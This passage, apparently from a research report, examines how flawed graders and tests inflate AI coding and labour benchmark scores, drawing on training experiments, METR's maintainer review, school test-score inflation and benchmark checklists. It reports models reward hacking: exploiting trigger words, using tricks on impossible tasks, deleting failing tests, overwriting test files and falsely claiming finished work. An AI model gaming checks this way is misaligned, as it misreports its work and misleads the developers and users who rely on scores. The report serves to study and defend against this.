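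The grader that checks only the decision failed differently. The model almost always got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps every explanation in a group passed and every advantage was zero. The grader's score was a perfect 1.000, but the true score hardly changed.

Random misreading did more damage here than in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, even though the nominal rate of 15% is similar. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they count errors in different things. Here, each of ten facts is misread 15% of the time, so about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading.

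The model judge, Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm. It had overrated the starting model's explanations, scoring them 0.884 instead of 0.731, and the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit the judge. But the judge usually ranked explanations correctly, and training depends mainly on which answers in a group score higher than the others. This was a single run, so it doesn't show that model judges are generally safe.

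### What an audit before training can predict

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the graders without training anything. They wrote explanations with known faults, such as padding or missing facts, and measured what they call the selection error, which is how often a grader scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. It was 50.4% for the grader that scores only the decision, no better than chance, and 20.8% for the one that can't detect padding. The judge's selection error was 9.0%, measured in a later audit on cases like those used in training.

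They then fitted a formula to the true score that each faulty grader cost the model, compared with training on the exact score:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a non-zero advantage

β was 1.81 for graders that overrate work on average and 0.77 for graders that underrate it. An overly generous grader can reward a bad habit that the model is able to learn, while an overly strict one mostly fails to reward good answers.

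The formula is better at identifying dangerous graders than at predicting how much they will lower the true score. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted it after the first set of runs, then repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and other settings. The grader that can't detect padding lowered the true score in all ten new runs, clearly in seven. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the fitted values of β fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller losses, but none worked.

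### Leaky tests against stronger ones

Zhang tested a grader whose flaws nobody had planted. The tasks came from MBPP, which Plesner and colleagues also used. MBPP has about three original tests per task, and EvalPlus adds about 105 more. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original, leaky tests as the reward and another with the extra tests. Both copies trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, and Zhang repeated the comparison five times with different random seeds.

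On 292 new tasks, graded with the extra tests, the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points in favour of the leaky tests to 0.74 points in favour of the stronger ones. During training, however, the model with the leaky tests had earned 8.37 points more reward. Judged by training reward alone, it would have seemed a much better programmer.

The small difference is less reassuring because neither version improved much. Both gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and about 1.7 points on the other new tasks. The interval includes a loss of 0.7 points, which would be a quarter or more of that gain.

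The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. Of the programs that passed, 14.5% were wrong in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the share stayed nearly constant, as in the duration example. Untrained models wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have kept errors the model already made without teaching it new ones. The share didn't grow over 800 steps in two other small models either, although in one of them a modest rise could easily have gone undetected.

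Here "wrong" means that a program failed the extra tests, which have faults of their own. Zhang checked all 2,821 false passes from the main experiment and confirmed that 47.6% were real errors. In many of the others, the extra tests were too strict or used input that the task doesn't allow.

In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the grader, every program that passed failed the extra tests, so the reward could only favour wrong programs. When right and wrong programs passed in the same group, they earned the same advantage, so training favoured neither.

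### Why the results differ

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect grader good enough in their paper's title, but a single word ruined the models that Egashira and colleagues trained. Gupta and Joshi conclude that most such contradictions disappear once one asks whether the model can find the grader's error and reproduce it. A model can't learn to produce a false pass that occurs at random, but it can easily learn to name more facts or write "python" if it sometimes does so already.

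If the model can reach the grader's error, the effect on its capability then depends on whether exploiting the error interferes with giving right answers. The model can say "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, so it kept most of what it had learned. When it invents the output of a program, it does so instead of doing the arithmetic. Padding falls between these two cases, because a padded explanation usually still contains the important facts.

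The leaky tests probably did little harm because no single habit was rewarded on every task, even though the model could reach the errors they rewarded and a careless program conflicts with a correct one. "Certainly" works on every question, but a missing test for one function helps only a program with the matching error. Zhang looked at one task that kept letting errors through and found 55 different wrong programs. The experiment doesn't rule out that a model could learn to leave out input checks in general if most tasks had the same gap, such as tests that never use malformed input.

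The size of the model and the length of training also limit what the experiments can show. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, models began to exploit six of the eight biases planted in a judge after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. With another grader, the reward and the true score diverged only near step 450, so a run of 400 steps would have looked safe. A stronger model may find an exploit sooner because it can produce more kinds of answers. Egashira and colleagues saw the same delays, plateaus and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter model, but most of the controlled evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

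### What developers report about leading models

Developers of leading models publish some evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for coding problems that are impossible to solve properly, so a model can succeed only by some kind of trick. The table shows how often two models used a trick.

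| Model | No special instruction | Told not to use such tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

A companion page, *Reward Hacking*, lists deleting failing tests instead of fixing them as an unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have finished a task.

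These results show that leading models still exploit graders under pressure, and that a plain instruction helps but doesn't solve the problem. They don't show how often scores on ordinary work are inflated, because most real tasks have a proper solution. To measure that, a developer would have to grade the same attempts with both the tests the model could see and hidden ones, then report how many passed only the visible tests.

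Zhang notes that deliberately exploiting graders can also lead a model to misbehave more widely, but it isn't clear that honest mistakes in leaky tests have this effect.

### What trainers can do

The easiest precaution is to audit the grader before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false passes.

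An audit of a judge can use pairs of answers in which one is known to be worse, for example because it is padded, empty or confidently wrong. If the judge often rates the worse answer higher, the trainer should fix the judge first. The trainer can also run a few training steps and count the groups in which every answer gets the same reward. If there are many, the model needs harder tasks or a grader that makes finer distinctions.

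An audit finds only the weaknesses that someone thought to test, or that the untrained model already triggers. During training, the trainer should therefore regularly send a random sample of new answers to a better grader, such as a larger test suite or an expert, and track two numbers:

- **The true score on the sample.** If it stops rising while the reward keeps going up, the model has reached a plateau. If it falls, the model is getting worse.
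- **The share of passing answers that are wrong.** If it rises, the model is moving towards the grader's flaw.

The gap between the reward and the true score can be misleading when considered alone. In the duration example, it grows from 12 points to 23, although the model never comes to prefer careless programs over right ones and the share of passing programs that are wrong stays at 23%. If that share rose to 40%, comparing 100 passing answers from before the change with 100 from after it would give a difference of 17 points, with a standard error of about 6.5. That is enough to detect the rise about three times in four.

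The model may learn to fool the better grader too. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained against judges that reason before they decide. The models' answers also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used as ground truth. People, or tests that run the work, should therefore check some of the sample.

When the true score falls, the safest response is to stop training, repair the grader and restart from a version of the model saved before the fall. If training continues from the current model with a better grader, the model may keep its habit of exploiting the old one. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between the faulty grader and a correct one. When they used the correct grader once every ten steps, runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger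 and learned to combine it with right answers.

Repairs to a judge can be incomplete in the same way. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers retrained a judge on the phrases that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen, but a new search found other phrases that still passed 9% to 31% of the time. Adjusting rewards for known error rates can help with random mistakes, but nobody had tested this against errors that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tried any defence against such errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

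Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a grader that is too strict over one that is too generous, if a trainer has to choose. Rad and colleagues' results support this, since false passes did more harm than false fails when s − f was the same. But Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study of school mathematics in which random false fails did more harm. And if a grader fails every right answer to a task, as some of the SWE-Gym tests may do, no attempt earns a reward and the model can't learn the task at all.

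## Check the score against an independent measure of the capability

The checks so far can miss faults in a grader that nobody thinks to look for. A developer can get around this by measuring the same capability in a second way, one that hasn't been used as a target for optimization, and seeing whether the gain appears there too. If a new version has only become better at satisfying the grader, its score will rise but the second measurement will not.

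### What makes a second measure independent

The second measure for the duration function could use last month's timesheet entries, exactly as employees typed them. A payroll clerk works out the correct number of minutes for each entry or marks it as malformed, and the developer counts how often the program's output matches the clerk's answers.

This measure uses different items and a different grader, and nobody has used its results to choose between programs. Grading new items with the old kind of test would produce the same kind of false passes. Using a new grader on the old items would not reveal whether a model had memorized them. If the team starts choosing versions by the clerk's figures, those figures become a target too. Items could also come from paid work for real clients, which the Remote Labor Index uses.

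Two measures can agree in one respect and disagree in another, so it helps to compare them in three ways:

| Compare | Question | What can spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Is as much of the work good as the score suggests? | One measure has harder tasks or a stricter standard |
| Rankings | Do the systems come in the same order? | The systems are too close for the sample size |
| Gains | Does a new version improve as much on both? | The units differ, or one measure is near its maximum |

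A difference between the score and the independent measure doesn't show that anyone has exploited the grader. The difference can grow while the share of passing work that is wrong stays the same, as in the earlier training example. It therefore helps to check whether the ratio between the two measures has changed, as well as to compare their gains.

### The precedent from schools

Education researchers have compared gains in this way for decades. In the 1990s, Kentucky teachers could earn bonuses if scores on the state test, KIRIS, improved enough, and schools could face sanctions if they didn't (Education Week, 1998). Some pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no such rewards or penalties.

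Between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test, KIRIS, but fell slightly on the national test, NAEP. Daniel Koretz, who studied the state's gains for RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, told Education Week (2008) that the two sets of scores should have moved more or less together, and called the KIRIS gains bogus.

Texas had a similar gap. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-grade reading scores in 1994 and 1998. On the state test, pupils gained between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the group. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 and pupils of colour 0.15.

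They used standard deviations because pass rates depend on each test's pass mark and don't reflect changes among pupils far above or below it. They also compared Texas with the rest of the country, where NAEP reading scores had risen as well. Only white pupils in Texas had gained more than the national average, by 0.08 standard deviations.

Part of an inflated score gain can reflect real improvement. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP over four years, substantially more than pupils nationally, but their gains on the state test were much larger than their NAEP gains.

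NAEP was a good second measure because a national panel, not the state, decided what it should cover, and people with no stake in the results ran it. Each pupil answered only a sample of its questions, so the test could cover more material. In Texas, teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, and the state published each year's questions and asked very similar ones the next year.

Matching a test closely to the curriculum doesn't prevent score inflation. Koretz points out in Education Week (2008) that KIRIS was based on the state's standards and still produced some of the most serious known cases. Scores become inflated when teachers can predict what the test covers and neglect important material it leaves out.

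Researchers disagree about what inflates test scores. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps questions whether high stakes alone do so and points to other factors, such as lax test security. How to fix a test depends on the cause, but comparing its scores with NAEP can reveal a gap either way.

*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) adds that evidence that a test was valid when little depended on its scores isn't enough to justify using it to hold schools accountable. Likewise, if an AI benchmark agreed well with expert opinion before developers began to compete on it, someone has to check that agreement again afterwards.

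### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a comparison of this kind for SWE-bench Verified, to find out whether patches that pass the tests are good enough for a project to merge into its code.

METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from.

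The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had once accepted all of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. There was a gap in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

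The gap is less certain than its standard error implies, because METR treated the 68% as exact. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That alone would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% and make the gap look larger.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. This could have hidden valid patches that the tests wrongly failed, so the maintainers also looked at 31 failing patches for 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task, though METR hadn't chosen these patches at random.

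The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem, some because they broke other code, and others because they worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. The main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that patches which would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems, though the acceptance rate hardly rose.

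METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
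| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, mainly because of its code quality. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark take a similar amount of time, and METR trusts only the large difference in levels.

The evidence that the adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score is weak. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

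We would also expect a slower rise if maintainers accept a fixed share of passing patches, so it doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are better at exploiting the tests.

A post on the blog Entropic Thoughts went further and concluded that language models hadn't become better at programming for over a year, because a flat line predicted METR's acceptance rates better than a rising one. The data covered only five models, which is far too few to support that conclusion.

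METR doesn't claim that the models had reached a limit. Each model had one attempt and couldn't revise its patch after a review, whereas a human developer usually would. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also judged patches for old issues without the projects' usual automated checks, though METR made things easier for the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

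The models tested were already somewhat old when the study appeared. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that the study left out GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, said that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

### Comparisons with 2026 models

Studies of newer models have used other measures. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses a 19-day period in June 2026 when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

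Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, where developers propose code changes as pull requests, with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. When Fable 5 was available, the share of its users' pull requests that were merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also found no clear change among developers who switched to the new model in five releases of other Claude models (−0.9 points, from −1.9 to 0.2).

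Before those releases, 95% of the switchers' pull requests were already merged within a week, so the merge rate could have risen by at most 5 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors. A merge in this study therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, not that an independent reviewer approved the code.

Hua did check outcomes with more room to improve. The share merged within an hour started at about 75% and didn't clearly change, and neither did the number of merges per week. Hua suspects that developers mostly give these models tasks that older models can already do. If so, the benchmark gain could be real but of little use to these developers.

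METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a gain that did carry over to a research task. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had a single task, but that task had an advantage over counting merges because a better model could keep making the program faster.

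Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to measure directly whether maintainers would merge a model's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks and the grading criteria. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks.

Subtracting either figure from the model's 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro would not measure inflation, because the tasks are different and FrontierCode gives partial marks for quality but zero if the work fails any essential criterion. FrontierCode also uses tests and model judges to apply its criteria, so it can share the weaknesses of both. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so a comparison over time also has to use a single version.

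Some of the quality problems that METR's maintainers complained about persist in newer models. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,728 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, including some by 2026 models. One check flagged 3,753 pieces of code as unneeded edits, 43% of which were outside the code that the developers' own fix had changed. A maintainer may well reject an unneeded edit, which tests usually can't detect.

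### How the second measure can mislead

A small sample can make an independent measure too noisy to show whether a gain is real. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024. On average, state tests overstated progress by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. But about half of the variation among states' two-year NAEP trends was sampling error, so a gap between the two tests in one state over two years may be due to that error alone.

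They found that combining state test scores with NAEP can be better than using NAEP alone. The state tests are biased, but they cover nearly every pupil, so they have much less sampling error. Researchers can use that extra precision by correcting for the average bias.

The second measure may also test something different. One FrontierCode task is to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of longer warnings and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but the patch fails because the maintainers' criteria require the function for the whole message. The requirement is reasonable, since a later change to the function would affect only the first line, but it tests how easy the code is to maintain, not whether it works. Asking reviewers for a separate verdict on each, as METR did with its reasons for rejection,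 keeps the two from being confused.

Two measures can also share a flaw. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied patches that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Most of the tests that came with merged patches also passed on the original, slow code. A patch could therefore pass its tests and get a maintainer's approval without anyone having shown that it made the software faster. Timing the program before and after the patch would have been a better second measure.

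Later events can reveal problems that reviewers miss. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. The pull requests that needed a fix had looked nearly the same as the others when they were merged. However, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from 717 cases that merge results reflect both the agent's ability and the project's way of working.

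Changes in who or what gets measured can create a false gain. Kentucky's average NAEP reading score rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but the share of pupils left out of the average also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. Wise estimated how much the exclusions mattered by using the pupils' results on KIRIS, the test that NAEP was supposed to check. According to School Reform News, Wise found that the exclusions mattered little, and federal officials accepted the gain as real. The article objects that KIRIS was unreliable and that most of the excluded pupils may not have taken a proper reading test on it.

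Experiments with developers have had a similar problem. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to join a new study because they would have had to do some of the work without AI. If these developers benefit most from AI, the study will underestimate how much it helps. The researchers decided that their data were too unreliable to show the current effect.

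*Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) recommends relying on several measures. They are most useful when their weaknesses differ, as with blind review by engineers and a count of faults customers later report.

### Reading a gain of 20 points on one measure and 4 on the other

Suppose a team trains a coding assistant against a test suite. The team also sets aside 200 customer requests that played no part in development. Both versions attempt them, and engineers who don't know which version wrote the code accept or reject each result. All the numbers are invented:

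| Measure | Old version | New version | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, 400 tasks | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 3.4 points |
| Engineers, 200 requests | 30% | 34% | 4 points | 4.7 points |

The 95% interval for the engineers' gain runs from about −5 to 13 points. The new version may be no better than the old one, but a 20-point improvement on customers' requests is very unlikely.

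That doesn't yet show that training taught the model to exploit the tests. For the old version, the engineers' figure was 60% of the test score. If that ratio had stayed the same, the new version's test score of 70% would correspond to an engineers' figure of 42%, a gain of 12 points. The actual gain was 8 points smaller, but this shortfall has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 requests, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, and the same shortfall would be much harder to attribute to chance.

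The engineers can read the new version's programs for the test tasks that only it passes. If many of them fail on malformed input, the tests are rewarding incomplete programs. If the programs work and the engineers object only to their style, the new version has improved at solving the problem, and the second measure was partly measuring style. The engineers should also check whether the customer requests were so easy or so hard that a better model would do little better on them.

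## Questions for judging whether a score tracks the capability

Most readers who see that a score has risen from 50% to 74% don't have time to run every check themselves, but they can ask what the developer has checked. Of the twelve questions below, the first two can be answered from the announcement alone. Answering questions 3 to 8 requires the tasks, the grader and some of the graded work, and answering questions 9 and 10 requires the developer's own records.

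A bad answer to one of these questions limits the claims a score can support, without making the score false. The last column gives a claim that still holds if the answer is bad or unknown. A "trusted verdict" comes from a source that can catch what the grader misses, such as an engineer with better tests.

| | Question | Evidence that answers it | Warning sign | What may still be claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
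| 1 | What capability does the score stand for? | A plain description of the work, its users and the version tested | A broad word such as "coding", with no list of tasks | This version got this score on these tasks |
| 2 | Did anything change besides the system? | Both versions run with the same tasks, tools, budget and grader | A new time limit, grader or task list | Each score separately, but not the difference as a gain |
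| 3 | Which requirements does the grader leave unchecked? | A line-by-line comparison of the task and the grader | Tests that use only ordinary, valid input | The work does what the tests check |
| 4 | What does an empty answer score? | A run with a blank reply or an unchanged file | A result close to the system's own | The result on tasks that the empty answer fails |
| 5 | How often does wrong work pass? | Trusted verdicts on a random sample of the system's work | Nobody has looked for false passes | The share of work that passes, not the share that is right |
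| 6 | How often does correct work fail? | The same sample, including the failures | Tasks that every system fails | The system failed this grader, though it may be able to do the work |
| 7 | Does the grader reward features unrelated to quality? | Verdicts on pairs of answers that differ only in length, tone or formatting | Answers that grew longer or more confident as the score rose | The grader prefers the new answers |
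| 8 | Does the stated uncertainty include grader error? | An interval that also reflects the size of the calibration set | A margin based only on the number of tasks | The range of scores this grader would probably give on similar tasks |
| 9 | How much selection or training used this grader? | A count of the prompts, versions and training steps it scored | A winner quoted at the score that made it the winner | The grader prefers this version to the others it scored |
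| 10 | Did anyone measure the error rates again afterwards? | New trusted verdicts on the new version's work | Error rates older than the version | The old version's corrected score |
| 11 | Does the gain carry over to another measure? | Blind reviews, later faults, or a benchmark nobody tuned for | A large gain on one measure and none on the other | A gain on this benchmark |
| 12 | Has anyone read the work? | Notes and examples from a random sample of passes and failures | Totals with no examples | The score rose, for reasons nobody has checked |

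People often skip question 4 because the answer seems obvious. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied it to τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. On these, the grader passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. It would be better to require a reply that tells the customer why the change isn't possible than to drop the impossible requests, which would leave refusals untested.

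Question 11 can also get a falsely reassuring answer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two requirements from psychology. Measures of the same capability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other capabilities (discriminant validity). If a new coding score tracks a general-knowledge test as closely as it tracks other coding tests, its agreement with the coding tests may only show that newer models are better at most things.

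### Two published checklists

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmarks in which an AI system takes several steps, for example to edit files or book flights. It has 43 items in three parts:

- Task validity: a system should be able to complete the task if, and only if, it has the capability.
- Outcome validity: the grader should pass the work if, and only if, the task succeeded.
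- Reporting: the benchmark's developers should disclose its flaws, estimate their effect and give statistical uncertainty.

A grader that searches a reply for the right word should detect a "not" in front of it.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of the flaws lowered scores. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

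The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause with a SLEEP command and works out its contents from the delays. The grader only checked for a SLEEP command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting one anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran it. This flaw had inflated success rates by 32.5 points.

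Zhu and colleagues give every item equal weight and average the results within each part, which can hide a flaw serious enough to invalidate a benchmark's scores. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Their method counts this as one failed item, the same as forgetting to state a software version. Adding up the answers to the twelve questions would be a similar mistake, because one bad answer can be enough to invalidate a claim.

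*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines whether benchmarks measure the abilities they claim to measure. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmark articles from leading conferences. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately.

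The eight recommendations in "Measuring What Matters" are to define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, explain any reused data, prepare for models that have already seen the questions, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the whole design. One example it uses is AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large ones.

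Bean and colleagues also apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A wrong answer there can come from poor reading, poor reasoning or poor arithmetic, so they suggest separating the three. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but not clearly a valid test of logical reasoning in general.

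The checklist by Zhu and colleagues is much more detailed on questions 3 to 6, while the one by Bean and colleagues covers questions 1, 11 and 12 more fully. Neither includes measuring the grader's error rates again after a developer has optimized against it. Both are mainly for people who build benchmarks, so they cover little of what a developer later did to get a particular score. A benchmark could do well on both lists at release and still overstate the capability of a model trained against its grader a year later.

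Bean and colleagues, who come closest to addressing this problem, warn that repeated attempts to improve on a popular benchmark produce methods that suit only that benchmark. They recommend keeping some items secret, which is a good defence against memorized answers but doesn't protect against bias in the grader.

### A release note that reports a rise from 50% to 74%

Suppose a company announces that version 2 of its coding assistant solves 74% of programming tasks, up from 50%. The benchmark has 10,000 tasks, so the company reports a margin of error of less than one percentage point. It also cites an audit that found its grading tests pass 95% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones.

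A buyer sends the company the twelve questions and gets these replies:

| Questions | The company's reply |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The tasks are short functions, such as one that reads durations. Both versions had the same tasks, tools and tests. |
| 3 and 4 | The tests use only valid input. An empty file scores zero. |
| 5 and 6 | The tests pass 20% of wrong programs and fail 5% of right ones. |
| 7 and 8 | The tests ignore comments and style. The margin covers only the number of tasks. |
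| 9 and 10 | Version 2 trained against these tests for a month. The audit took place before that. |
| 11 and 12 | There is no second measure, and nobody has read version 2's programs. |

Most of these replies are acceptable. The problem is training for a month against tests that never use bad input, because the error rates may have changed since the audit.

With these numbers, as in the earlier example, version 2 is right 72% of the time if the grader's error rates haven't changed. If training has raised the false-pass rate to 60%, version 2 is right only 40% of the time, which is no better than version 1.

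Reading some of the passing programs would show which is true. About 8 in every 100 passing programs would be wrong in the first case, and about 49 in the second. In a random sample of 20, the buyer would expect one or two wrong programs in the first case and about ten in the second, which is usually enough to tell them apart. If the count fell in between, the buyer would need a larger sample.

Until someone does this, the buyer can say only that version 2, after training against the company's tests, passes them on 74% of short programming tasks. That may be enough for a buyer whose input always comes from a menu, if every false pass is a program that fails to reject bad input.

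### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is harder to judge, because people grade the work and the design avoids many of the usual faults. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as designing a ring, drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. Each has a client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours to produce. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide, by majority of three verdicts, whether a reasonable client would accept them. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

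The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

#### What the design answers well

The claim is concrete because every project is real work with a price and a finished example. Evaluators give an empty folder no credit, and they judge the whole result instead of relying on a fixed list of tests that could have gaps. In early trials, Mazeika and colleagues found that some work met every criterion in a detailed rubric but fell short of professional standards, especially in design.

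People review all the work, which answers much of question 12. In 2025 the researchers also rechecked every deliverable that had passed. This mattered because only about six of the best agent's projects had passed, so two mistakes would have changed its score by a third. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private, which makes it hard for a model to memorize the answers.

The index has also handled missing data well. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, when its score was 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the score would be 14.6% even if the model failed all 22 remaining projects.

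#### What stays open

The biggest unknown is how often the evaluators err at the new level. In 2025 they agreed on 94.4% of verdicts about whether the AI's work was acceptable, but this is weak evidence that they recognise quality, because almost all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Their comparisons between two AI deliverables are better evidence. They chose the same one of three options 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

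The check for false fails has a similar weakness. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 random cases, found no good work that the evaluators had rejected, and put the false-fail rate at 5.8% or less. But because so little of the work was acceptable, the sample probably contained only one or two good deliverables. The review shows that few of the failures were mistakes, but it can't show how often the evaluators reject good work.

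With a score of 41.3%, nearly a hundred projects pass, and their remaining faults are probably harder to see. In 2025 evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict, and Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often as AI work became more complex. So someone should measure evaluators' error rates again, with more time for each project.

Grader error is still very unlikely to explain the whole rise. If the true rate had stayed at 2.5%, the evaluators would have to be accepting about 40% of unacceptable work, even with a professional's version to compare it to. If they accept 10% of it and never reject good work, the true rate is about 35%. Sampling error adds roughly 6 points either way.

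An automated judge for the same projects shows how quickly old error rates can stop applying. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge on four earlier models until its overall pass rate matched the human figure of 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

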